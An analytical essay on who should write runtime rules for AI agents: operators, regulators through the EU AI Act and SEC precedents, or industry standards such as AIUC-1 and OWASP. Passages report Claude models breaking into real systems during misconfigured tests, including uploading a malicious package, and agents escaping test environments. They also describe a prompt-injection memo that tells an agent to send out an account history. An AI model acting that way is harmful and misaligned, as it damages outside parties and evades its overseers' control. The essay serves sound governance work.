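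Same-day changes are also less simple here, because adding or updating a history-based rule ends every open session governed by earlier history-based rules on that engine. The agents have to start again with a blank record and lose any approvals they had already obtained.

The most serious drawback may be the loss of automatic checking. AWS has software that turns Cedar rules into logical formulas and finds mistakes such as the useless permission for gold customers. It can't do this for conditions about history, which are also the easiest to get wrong. InfoQ retells an example from AWS in which an agent makes three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment, against a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet. Changing one word, so that the rule adds up requested transfers instead, stops the third.

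### Operators without specialists

A shop with a dozen employees probably has nobody who can write these rules. In Zorz's report, Brooker concedes that Dogwood rules can look hard to read and write.

AWS lets customers write rules in plain English. The customer supplies a document, and the software splits it into individual rules, sets aside those it can't enforce, and has a language model translate the rest. It then checks that each translation is valid and refers to tools that exist. The bank's rules came from the document it already gives its human staff, so its compliance team had done most of the thinking before the bank deployed any agents.

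The rejected rules are also useful because they show the bank which rules still need a person. An instruction to act in the customer's best financial interest gives the engine no particular action to check. A ban on wire transfers at weekends and on bank holidays is precise, but Dogwood cannot express days of the week.

Plain English makes the work easier, but the author still has to be exact. The engine can't apply "recently", only a specific period such as 30 minutes. A limit of three transfers an hour could apply to each customer or to each account, so the author has to specify which. However accurate AI-drafted rules are, someone at the company also has to compare each one with the original sentence, because automatic checks can't confirm that it matches what the author meant. AWS leaves that judgement to whoever owns the document.

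Templates like those Kaptein and colleagues propose reduce the work further, since many shops need similar rules for refund limits and approval steps. But the operator then writes little more than a number, and templates help less with unusual contracts or data, which are the main reason to have operators write the rules.

AWS doesn't seem to expect all its customers to manage alone. On 1 December it released a preview of Greenlight, a service that turns a customer's own guidelines into enforceable rules and uses mathematical proof to check that agents will stay within them (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). That week, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, told consultants and resellers that customers "need your help" to put such tools in place (Millward, 2026, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*). His listeners sell that help,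 so the remark is weak evidence of how badly customers need it, but it does suggest that outside consultants will write many of the rules attributed to operators.

Good figures on how many operators enforce runtime rules are hard to find. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) cites a McKinsey estimate that roughly 80% of organisations have already encountered risky behaviour from AI agents. But AWS sells a remedy for this, and the estimate doesn't measure how many organisations have rules. Wheatley writes that most businesses have a person review an agent's critical decisions, but gives no number. If that is right, most operators control their agents in some way, but many depend on reviewers who may be tired or hurried. Claude Code's users eventually stopped reading the requests they approved, which is a reason to doubt how well such review works.

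### Whether operators want strict rules

A strict rule causes the operator daily problems, such as delayed refunds and annoyed customers, while a loose one causes none until something goes wrong. An operator that writes its own rules may therefore raise the refund limit just to reduce interruptions, and a busy manager may never revisit the decision.

Operators can reply that they also bear the losses. This argument is convincing for refunds. If the agent pays out too much, the shop loses its own money, so the shop has good reason to find a sensible limit. It may reasonably accept a few bad refunds a month in exchange for faster service, and an outsider has little basis for objecting.

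The reply is weaker for the customer list. If the agent emails the list to a stranger, the customers may suffer fraud or embarrassment, while the shop loses some business and may pay a penalty, depending on the law. The shop's losses could be much smaller than the total harm, in which case its tolerance for loss is a poor guide to how strict the rule should be, even though it knows its data best. The case for operators is therefore strongest where the damage from a bad rule stays inside the company.

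### When experts make configuration errors

Knowing the system well doesn't prevent mistakes in setting it up. People who run cybersecurity tests on AI models know far more about security than most retailers do, but they can still make such mistakes. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during these tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

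The mistake was in the connections around the model, and a company using AgentCore could make a similar one. Brooker's argument assumes that the agent can send traffic only through the gateway. If the network settings leave open another route to the payment system, the agent can issue refunds above the $500 limit without the engine checking them.

Simpler errors are also possible. AWS has one log-only setting for each rule and another for the connection between the whole engine and a gateway, and the connection's setting overrides the rule's. A shop could see its refund limit marked as active even though the gateway isn't enforcing any rules.

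Software can catch some of these errors before they matter. In one AWS example, an author wants to permit refunds for gold or platinum customers but writes "and" instead of "or". Nobody belongs to both groups, so the rule permits no refunds, and the software reports this. In another example, a bulk discount for orders of 50 items or more excludes limited editions. The author changes the exclusion to cover only limited-edition orders above 200 items, so an order for 73 limited-edition items would now get the discount. A tired reviewer could easily miss this because the extra condition makes the rule look stricter, but AWS's software flags the new version as more permissive.

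Greenlight extends this kind of checking to gaps, conflicts and combinations of access that might let an agent do something its owner didn't intend. AWS says a customer will need to test each rule only once, because a proof covers every situation. But a proof is only as reliable as the description of the system it is based on, and one that assumed no internet connection would have been worthless in Anthropic's tests.

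## The case for controls required by regulators

The people on a leaked customer list didn't choose the rule that let the email through. Some, such as a relative whose address a customer gave for a delivery, may never have dealt with the shop. They have no contract through which to ask for a stricter rule, and they usually find out about a loose one only after it has failed.

A shop that sets stricter rules for its AI agent to protect others may lose business, because stricter rules mean more delays. US stockbrokers were in a similar position before 2010. Some let large customers send orders to the exchanges under the broker's identity without any checks, which was known as naked access. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which explains why the Securities and Exchange Commission was ending the practice, acknowledges that direct access could give customers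 faster trades and lower costs, and help brokers compete for orders. A broker that added checks on its own risked losing its fastest customers to one that didn't. A law that requires every broker to add checks removes that risk, whereas a vendor or an industry body can bind only the firms that deal with it.

A public authority also has to answer for its rules in ways that a company doesn't. The SEC published a draft rule in January 2010, received 47 comment letters and printed its replies. The draft didn't cover non-broker firms that traded directly on certain private venues. Nine letters discussed this gap, and the SEC closed it. Other commenters wanted the exchanges to do the checking, and the SEC refused and explained why. Voters influence the SEC only indirectly, through the politicians who appoint its members. Still, Anthropic needed nobody's agreement when it dropped its default block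 on pushing code to a project's main branch.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on both vendors, which it calls providers, and operators. The duties that matter most for runtime rules apply only to high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance, according to the law firm Cooley. An agent that pays refunds or tidies up code usually wouldn't count as high-risk. Microsoft's demonstration loan-officer agent, which checks credit scores and approves small loans, probably would if a bank used it to assess people in the EU.

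Three articles would then affect how the bank controls the agent. The first, the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, but the article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. For the loan agent, the article doesn't specify whether the log must include blocked actions or the version of each rule in force, which Kaptein and colleagues recommend recording.

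Even a detailed log of tool calls could leave out the cause of a failure. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from a reviewer who didn't really review anything. A log might show that a bank employee clicked "approve" but not whether the employee had the authority or the information to decide.

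The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the vendor to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or reverse its decisions, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

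None of this requires a person to approve a loan before the agent grants it. The safeguards must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so a bank might let its agent grant small loans alone and have an employee review them the next morning. Whether that is enough would depend on the size of the loans and how easily the bank could undo a mistake. A stop button alone would be a weak safeguard for an agent that can approve hundreds of loans before anyone presses it.

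*Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, argues that an agent's operator can show effective oversight only by recording whether each consequential action was permitted, denied or sent to a person. The post promotes an open-source tool that does this, so its author has an interest in this reading of the law. One reply objected that the more basic question is why anyone gave an agent permission to read, export and delete data, and that nobody regulates banks by reviewing every keystroke. A defender of the post answered that banks do score every transaction for fraud and send a small share to human reviewers. Recording a decision on each consequential action makes good sense for an agent that moves money, but Article 14 doesn't clearly require it.

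In one case, the article comes close to stating a complete runtime rule. An operator may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. For other high-risk systems, the vendor either builds in oversight measures or identifies measures for the operator to carry out. The vendor therefore does much of the drafting, even though a legislature imposed the duty.

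The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the operator's duties. The bank must follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority, and monitor the agent. If it has reason to think that following the instructions creates a serious risk, it must suspend the agent and tell the vendor and the authorities without undue delay. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell loan applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. As a concession to banks, following the internal governance rules in EU financial law counts as fulfilling the monitoring duty.

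Article 26 lets the operator decide how to organise its staff and resources for oversight. In practice, the bank has to name a reviewer, decide what that person may overrule, choose what triggers an intervention and set out an escalation route. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, lists these as evidence that oversight exists and warns that many firms rely on an organisational chart instead. The trigger might be a loan above 2,000 euros or an unusual run of approvals, but the three articles don't give the figure.

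### The new dates

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. For stand-alone systems, such as the loan agent, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Compliance guides written before July, including IAPP's, still give the old date. The regulation cites late technical standards, which a European standards committee is writing, and delays in setting up national authorities.

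Some agents will escape the duties for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. The grace period covers a whole type and model, so a vendor can keep selling new copies of an old design. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Agents change more often than most products, and a new underlying model might well count as a significant change in design, but a vendor would have reason to argue that it doesn't.

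### Guidance and voluntary commitments

Governments can issue guidance much sooner because nobody has to obey it. Singapore published a framework specifically for agents on 22 January 2026. As described in the digital ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), it advises any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them, to limit each agent's autonomy and access to tools and data, restrict the agent to approved services, and define when a person must approve an action. It also advises organisations to train the people who use the agent.

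This is closer to runtime rules than anything in the three EU articles, since an approval point is a rule that returns "escalate". But the company still decides where the approval points go. Singapore updated the framework on 20 May, after only four months, with case studies from real deployments and industry feedback on automation bias, multi-agent systems, and third-party agents, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

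US federal documents now refer to AI as "super intelligence", or SI. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told agencies to use the term but didn't change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* explained in November. An "SI agent" in these documents can therefore be an ordinary agent that sends emails.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) uses the term throughout. The three US agencies, responsible for standards, intelligence and cybersecurity, published it in October, after a summer in which models from several companies escaped their test environments and hacked real organisations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The document sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for companies that train or test highly capable agents, and adds that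 some operators may also find them useful.

The practice on technical controls recommends least privilege, so that an agent can reach only the information and tools its task requires. Where possible, a strict allowlist should limit the agent's network access to named destinations, and a monitored gateway should carry the traffic. The company should also write a policy for responding to defined situations and build software that enforces it automatically. Security staff should expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in their configuration. A company that followed this advice would probably have been better protected against the network error in Anthropic's tests.

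The agencies define a "control incident" narrowly, as one in which the agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and they count an attacker's planted text as an instruction. Silverlock's example, in which a ledger memo contains instructions for an agent to send out an account history, wouldn't qualify, although the recommended access limits would still help prevent it. The practices list the rules a company should write but leave the company to choose the allowlist and the responses.

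US bank regulators left even more to firms. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued joint guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, but the guidance still holds each bank responsible for governing the excluded systems, according to *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026). NIST has started separate work on agent standards. The paper also cites an advisory from US and allied security agencies that recommends checking policy at every call an agent makes, not only at startup.

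When no outside authority requires a decision, staff at financial firms can relax an agent's approval requirements a little at a time, until a system powerful enough to do serious damage still operates under the governance designed for a cautious trial. Each change looks reasonable, and nobody ever decides that the agent should have so much power. A law could at least require somebody senior to sign off on the limits once a year.

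The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on the same day as the executive order, may produce more concrete requirements. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed under the accord to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary. The six companies supply AI and chips, so the standards may have little effect on a shop's refund agent unless they cover the products these companies sell.

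### The Market Access Rule

The closest binding precedent for a runtime rule is the SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which requires US brokers to run automatic checks on orders before they reach an exchange. Trading software is much simpler than a language model, but it poses a similar problem because it acts faster than people can supervise it and its mistakes affect strangers.

The SEC illustrated the danger with a calculation. Trading software could place more than 1,000 orders a second. Suppose it malfunctions and keeps sending orders for 300 shares at $20 each, and the staff take two minutes to notice:

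1,000 orders × 120 seconds × 300 shares × $20 = $720 million

An alarm that relies on a person is too slow for this, so the rule requires the broker's system to reject the orders itself.

The rule requires two kinds of financial check. One rejects orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. The other rejects orders that look like mistakes because the price or size is unreasonable or the order seems to be a duplicate. For example, it should catch an order for 2 shares at $2,000 from someone who meant to buy 2,000 shares at $2. Other checks must stop orders that would break existing trading rules, such as a ban on trading a particular stock.

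The SEC also requires a broker to measure its exposure from the orders it has sent, whether or not they have become trades. A count of completed trades could lag behind a burst of orders, just as AWS's rule on completed transfers let three simultaneous payments through. One commenter wanted brokers to count only completed trades. The SEC refused, but it let brokers discount outstanding orders if a reasonable model supports the discount, because some trading strategies complete only a small share of their orders.

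A broker may divide a customer's limit among exchanges, but the parts can't add up to more than the whole. A customer with a $1 million limit and access to five exchanges could have $200,000 at each. If the customer used nothing at four of them, the limit at the fifth would still be $200,000, because the check there doesn't track trading at the others. An operator whose agents work in separate sessions, each with its own history, could control their total spending in the same way, by dividing one limit among the sessions.

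The SEC left brokers to set these limits themselves. Its rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires controls "reasonably designed to systematically limit the financial exposure of the broker or dealer". The SEC expected each broker to study a customer's business, finances and trading patterns before choosing a limit, then document the choice and keep it up to date. It rejected a single standard because a broker serving small investors needs different limits from one serving high-speed traders. Each year the broker must review its controls, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

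The broker must also keep "direct and exclusive" control of the checks, with a narrow exception for customers that are brokers themselves. It may use an exchange's tools, but it must make the decisions itself. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, from the brokerage industry's own regulator, still lists firms that let a trading venue set their limits or that use a supplier's tool without understanding how it works. A comparable rule for agents would allow an operator to buy Microsoft's policy engine but not to accept its default limits without considering them.

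The five jobs in writing a rule are split between the SEC, which sets the goal and the general form, and the broker, which sets the numbers and maintains the checks. The chief executive's certificate is a kind of approval, but it covers the whole system rather than each rule.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, had been subject to the rule for just over a year when its software malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the failure in detail. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's account.

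Knight had updated the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the switch that activated it. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares in 2005 and never retested the function. When customers' orders reached this server, it kept buying and selling after they had been filled.

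In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and $3.15 billion of short positions, which are bets that a price will fall. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that Knight lost more than $460 million and came close to bankruptcy. A group of investors saved it, and it later merged with another trading firm, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*.

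Other traders, who had no say in how Knight tested its software, were also affected. Some got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during those 45 minutes and the price moved by more than 10%.

Knight had a $2 million maximum position for the account that collected the unwanted shares, but hadn't connected this limit to anything that could block an order. If the $6.65 billion had built up at a steady rate, the account would have passed its limit in about one second. Knight relied on a person watching a screen that didn't display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them.

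The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty fourteen months later, in its first case under the rule. It also required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it probably gave the firm little additional reason to be careful.

The Knight case suggests that operators may not write good rules even when they bear the losses. Knight had every reason to connect its $2 million limit to its order system but didn't, and it bore an enormous loss. Regulation was useful here because the rule specified the missing check.

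The Knight case is also awkward for regulators, because the law already required the missing check. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm complied, but it had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the order-splitting program malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that, because of a drafting error, stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. He didn't notice the error and believed the controls were adequate. A regulator can't learn much from an annual signature if the person signing relies on colleagues who misunderstood what they were supposed to check.

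One failure can't show how well the rule works, because nobody counts the bad orders that other brokers' systems rejected. But FINRA's 2026 findings still include unreasonable limits, fifteen years after the rule took effect. A regulator that wanted more from a similar rule for agents would need to test whether the software blocks a forbidden action, instead of reading a description of the software.

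### Law as slow, general and national

Critics of mandated controls say law can't keep up with software. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for the loan agent will begin 40 months later. Anthropic released auto mode and changed one of its default rules in a fraction of that time. A law that listed forbidden commands would be out of date before anyone had to follow it.

A law that requires a check without fixing its contents can last much longer than one that fixes them. The Market Access Rule doesn't depend on any programming language, and brokers can change their limits whenever they like. It also arrived fairly quickly, with the first compliance date about eighteen months after the draft. The EU's 2026 amendments took only about eight months from proposal to entry into force, although much of what they did was delay other duties.

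The SEC let brokers set their own numerical limits, so they could start work at once, while the EU wanted technical standards first and postponed its requirements when those standards were late. Leaving details to firms seems faster, but a firm may choose inadequate controls, as Knight did.

A second complaint is that words like "appropriate" and "effective" are too vague for an engineer to build from. Official guidance can add some detail. The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, devotes more than thirty pages to Article 14. In April 2014, according to the legal news site Mondaq, SEC staff published answers on how brokers should set limits and what exclusive control means, but brokers had already been subject to the rule since 2011.

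Legislators can also suggest specific safeguards without requiring them. The EU's July amendments ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. A vendor whose system could foreseeably produce such images must have reasonable safeguards, and the regulation's introductory text suggests several, including "runtime prompt guardrails". The vendor may choose others if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. The suggestions give engineers a starting point without ruling out better methods.

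Other harms are harder to turn into a precise rule. The SEC could require a limit on exposure because every order has a dollar value, but the sensitivity of a customer list has no comparable unit. Kaptein and colleagues' sensitivity labels would provide a number, but two companies could give the same list a 2 and a 4, and a regulator would have trouble proving either wrong. The case for a mandated control is therefore stronger for agents that make payments than for agents that handle confidential text. Legislators could still require human approval before actions they can describe clearly, as they have for biometric matches.

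The last complaint is that agents work across borders, while most laws apply only within them. A company with agents in several countries faces advice in Singapore, mostly voluntary commitments in the US and binding duties in the EU. It might run separate sets of rules, or apply the strictest everywhere to save trouble. Cooley points out that EU law also covers companies elsewhere if people in the EU use their systems' output. Enforcing it against a small foreign firm with no European office would be much harder.

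The SEC had an advantage that AI regulators mostly lack. Only registered brokers can be members of a US stock exchange, so a foreign trader's orders have to pass through a firm that the SEC supervises. Nobody needs a licence to connect an agent to an email account. Banks need a licence to operate, so their regulators have similar power over any agent that approves loans or moves deposits. US bank regulators chose not to use that power in their April guidance.

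## The case for standards written by industry bodies

Official rules differ from country to country, but a company can apply one industry standard to all its agents and ask its suppliers to do the same. Suppliers benefit too, because they can send every customer the same audit report instead of answering each large customer's own list of security questions.

Industry bodies can also pool knowledge from vendors, who mostly see failures in their own products, and operators, who see only their own agents. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced in September that OWASP's 2026 list of the main risks in language-model applications drew on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires, ranked third. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, said this was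 the risk on which expert opinion and the incident record matched most clearly. Zenity sells protection against this risk, but the ranking did not depend on any one company's claims.

A published standard also gives outside auditors something to check the shop's rules against. A business customer or an insurer usually can't inspect those rules itself, and might not know what to look for if it could. If auditors use the same standard everywhere, an insurer can compare the shop with other firms before deciding what to charge for covering its agents.

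Industry bodies can revise their standards without waiting for a legislature. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, had an update in the first quarter of 2026 and another release on 15 July.

### How a standard is made

The formal route is much slower. ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country. Its standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023 from a committee that ISO runs jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

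Such a standard starts as a proposal, often from one of the national bodies, and the committee votes on whether to take it up. A working group of experts writes a draft and revises it in response to the committee's comments. The draft then goes to all the national bodies for a twelve-week vote. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the group makes technical changes after that, the members vote again on the final text. The process typically takes about three years. ISO reviews each published standard at least every five years.

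A company that wants to be certified to an ISO standard hires a certification body, preferably one that a national accreditation body has vetted. ISO itself doesn't audit anyone. The auditors read the company's policies, interview its staff and look for evidence that people do what the policies require. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

The voting makes it harder for one company to dictate the text, and it gives governments a reason to trust the result. But voting is slow, so the argument that industry bodies can write rules quickly applies mainly to less formal bodies. Late technical standards, for example, helped to delay the EU's requirements for high-risk AI systems.

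### Open communities and certifiers

Anyone can contribute to OWASP's projects, and countries don't vote on them. Hundreds of experts helped shape its list of the main risks for agents, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025). The list is voluntary, and OWASP doesn't certify companies against it. Security vendors are among the project's sponsors.

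The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit whose members include cloud companies and their customers, also works by consensus. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported in July that the current version of its AI Controls Matrix has 247 control objectives in 18 domains and aligns with its older matrix for cloud services, so a company can manage both together. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) described the accompanying assessment and audit materials as at least as important as the extra controls.

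The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a business that writes the AIUC-1 standard and accredits the outside auditors who assess companies against it. AIUC also runs repeated technical tests of each agent, reviews all the results and issues the certificate. It disclosed its commercial interest in outside audits in *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. In the same submission, it warned that relying on a few auditors or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". As with Claude Code's default rules, a check missing from a popular standard could leave the same gap at every certified company.

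### What the texts require of an agent

A policy engine couldn't run any of the four main texts as written, but some come closer than others:

| Text | Author | Binding? | Nearest thing to a runtime rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Open community | No | Advice to limit an agent's autonomy and privileges |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | National standards bodies, through ISO and IEC | Only if a contract or law requires it | Duties to use AI as intended and to record events |
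| AI Controls Matrix | Non-profit alliance | Only if a contract requires it | Control objectives on identity and access |
| AIUC-1 | Private company | Only if a contract requires it | Approved tools, checks on parameters, transaction caps |

Giskard (2025), which tests AI systems, lists all ten dangers in the OWASP list, from "Agent Goal Hijack" to "Rogue Agents". Each OWASP entry includes attack scenarios and advice on prevention. Goal hijack would cover the leaked customer list if an attacker's hidden text had caused the agent to send it. The list's main principle is "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, limited tasks. A developer following this principle might not give a reporting agent an email tool. But a policy engine can't check for "least agency", so the developer has to write a list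 of permitted tools for it to enforce.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the company deploying an agent, not for the agent itself. The company must have an AI policy, assess risks, assign responsibilities and keep improving its procedures. An annex adds 38 controls, which a company may leave out if it can justify doing so. One requires the company to use AI systems only as intended, and another requires it to decide when a system should record events, at minimum while the system is in use. An auditor could find that a shop has a good procedure for setting refund limits without checking whether $500 is sensible or whether the gateway enforces it, a mistake similar to one Knight Capital's compliance department made.

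The AI Controls Matrix is more technical. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* describes it as "vendor-agnostic". Limits on what an agent may reach would naturally go in its domain on identity and access management. Another domain has 13 controls for protecting the model, but these wouldn't stop an agent from emailing a file. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Implementation & Auditing Guidelines (Frameworks)* (2025) adds separate advice for each role, so a shop and the supplier of its agent can see which of them should do what. That would help satisfy Koch's demand that every control have a named owner, but the two companies would still have to write the rules.

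### A refund under AIUC-1

AIUC-1 comes closest to runtime rules because it applies to particular agents. Its control B006 requires safeguards to stop agents from "performing actions beyond intended scope and authorized privileges", and control D003 deals with unsafe tool calls. For each control, AIUC lists what a company "should" do and what it "may" do. A company "should" restrict its agent to approved tools and services, check a call's parameters before the call executes, and cap transactions. Checking each call against a written policy before it runs, which is the full procedure for a runtime rule, is listed only as something a company "may" do, as is requiring human approval for sensitive actions.

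AIUC's submission gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or picks the wrong payment tool. The company shows the auditor its list of permitted tools, its transaction limits, its records of tool calls and, if it has chosen to have one, its approval step. An independent tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority, and the company must record what went wrong, how it fixed the problem and what risk remains. AIUC-1 requires outside experts to test tool calls at least every three months.

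These tests are one of the best arguments for this kind of standard. Knight's annual certificate didn't reveal its missing check, but a tester who tries to obtain a forbidden refund would notice if the limit wasn't enforced. The shop still chooses the limit, because AIUC lets the company decide how much risk to accept. A $500 cap would satisfy D003, and a $5,000 cap presumably would too.

The email with the customer list is harder to cover. AIUC-1 requires companies to limit an agent's access to data and to prevent leaks of personal information, but none of the recommended controls for these requirements depends on whether the agent read the database before sending the email. A shop could probably meet the requirements with restricted access and a text filter, even though the filter would miss some leaks.

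AIUC-1 is weaker than the EU's AI Act on human oversight. Article 14 of the Act requires vendors of high-risk systems to give people a way to halt them, while AIUC-1 makes mechanisms to pause or stop an agent optional. A bank could therefore buy a certified loan agent that didn't meet the law. AIUC's advice on records is more specific than the Act's Article 12. It recommended to the Financial Stability Board that firms record each tool call with its parameters and results, the permissions the agent used, the outcome of every policy check, and any human approval. It advised against relying on the model's own account of its reasoning, which may not reflect what produced the action.

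A certificate can also go out of date quickly, since a new model or tool may change what an agent does. AIUC told the Board that firms should reassess an agent after such changes, and that a supplier's certificate doesn't prove that a customer has set the agent up properly. For example, a shop that buys a certified refund agent still has to test the limits it sets for that agent.

### NIST's work on agents

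A government can also organise standards work and leave most of the drafting to industry. NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* commits the agency to supporting "industry-led" standards and US leadership in international standards bodies, community-developed open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. *New NIST Initiative Aims to Promote Secure, Interoperable Agentic AI Systems* (Collins, 2026) reports that the trade group ITI had urged policymakers to encourage industry-led standards in a paper published three months earlier. The results won't be binding, but the law firm Pillsbury points out that NIST's frameworks often influence what customers require from suppliers and what regulators expect.

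The work on identity and authorisation is the most relevant to runtime rules. AWS's refund rule, for example, is safe only if no other agent can log in as "refund-agent". If the shop's agent passes a task to a supplier's agent, the next gateway also has to identify whose authority the second agent has. A NIST concept paper, open for comment until 2 April, explores how companies could use existing identity standards to authenticate agents and define their permissions, and may lead to a demonstration project. NIST staff have since begun a series of posts on the subject. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), published in August, argues for a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October, covers design. A common way to identify agents would let the shop apply one rule to agents from several vendors, although the shop would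 still decide what each agent may do.

NIST's planned control overlays could come closer to rules. US federal agencies choose their security controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, and an overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. Some controls are templates. One limits failed logins, for example, but leaves the organisation to set the number of attempts, the period and the response. An overlay for agents could include a similar template for denied actions, which Claude Code's auto mode already limits, and might even recommend a number.

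NIST has proposed five overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and an outline of the overlay for predictive AI in January 2026, which it opened to comments before writing a first public draft. NIST last updated the project's official page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on 20 October, and the main change was a new name for the project. The page listed no draft for agents, fourteen months after the concept paper.

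On 9 November NIST published a new draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), its guide to attacks on machine learning, which is meant to give other standards a common vocabulary. AIUC-1 already recommends the guide to testers, but its July release named the 2023 edition, even though NIST had published a newer one in March 2025. A standard can fall behind the documents it depends on even with several releases a year.

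### Whether general standards are enforceable

Joshi and colleagues object that standards specify what a company must control but not how to enforce it, citing B006 as an example. A company can accept B006 in full and still have no software that stops the email. Somebody has to turn the requirement into a decision about each tool call. Their objection is slightly too harsh for AIUC-1's July release, which mentions optional checks before execution but contains no rules for them to apply.

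Vendors have started to fill this gap. Aguardic sells policies that it matches to AIUC-1's requirements, and for B006 it offers restrictions on tool calls and on access to other software. In this arrangement, the industry body sets the goal and the vendor drafts the rule, but the operator still has to define which data is public, internal or confidential.

Defenders of general standards can reply that leaving out detail makes the standards last longer. B006 doesn't mention email or Cedar, so AIUC doesn't have to revise it whenever a vendor releases a new tool or policy language. A hospital and a shop can both follow it even though their rules have little in common. This is a convincing reason to keep the goal general, but a customer who sees the same certificate at two companies could wrongly assume that their agents operate under similar limits.

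Industry bodies can also write more precise standards when the subject allows it. The CIS Benchmarks list exact security settings for common products, and the OWASP Core Rule Set contains rules that web firewalls can run. The same firewall rules can serve many websites because attacks look much the same everywhere, but a refund limit depends on the shop.

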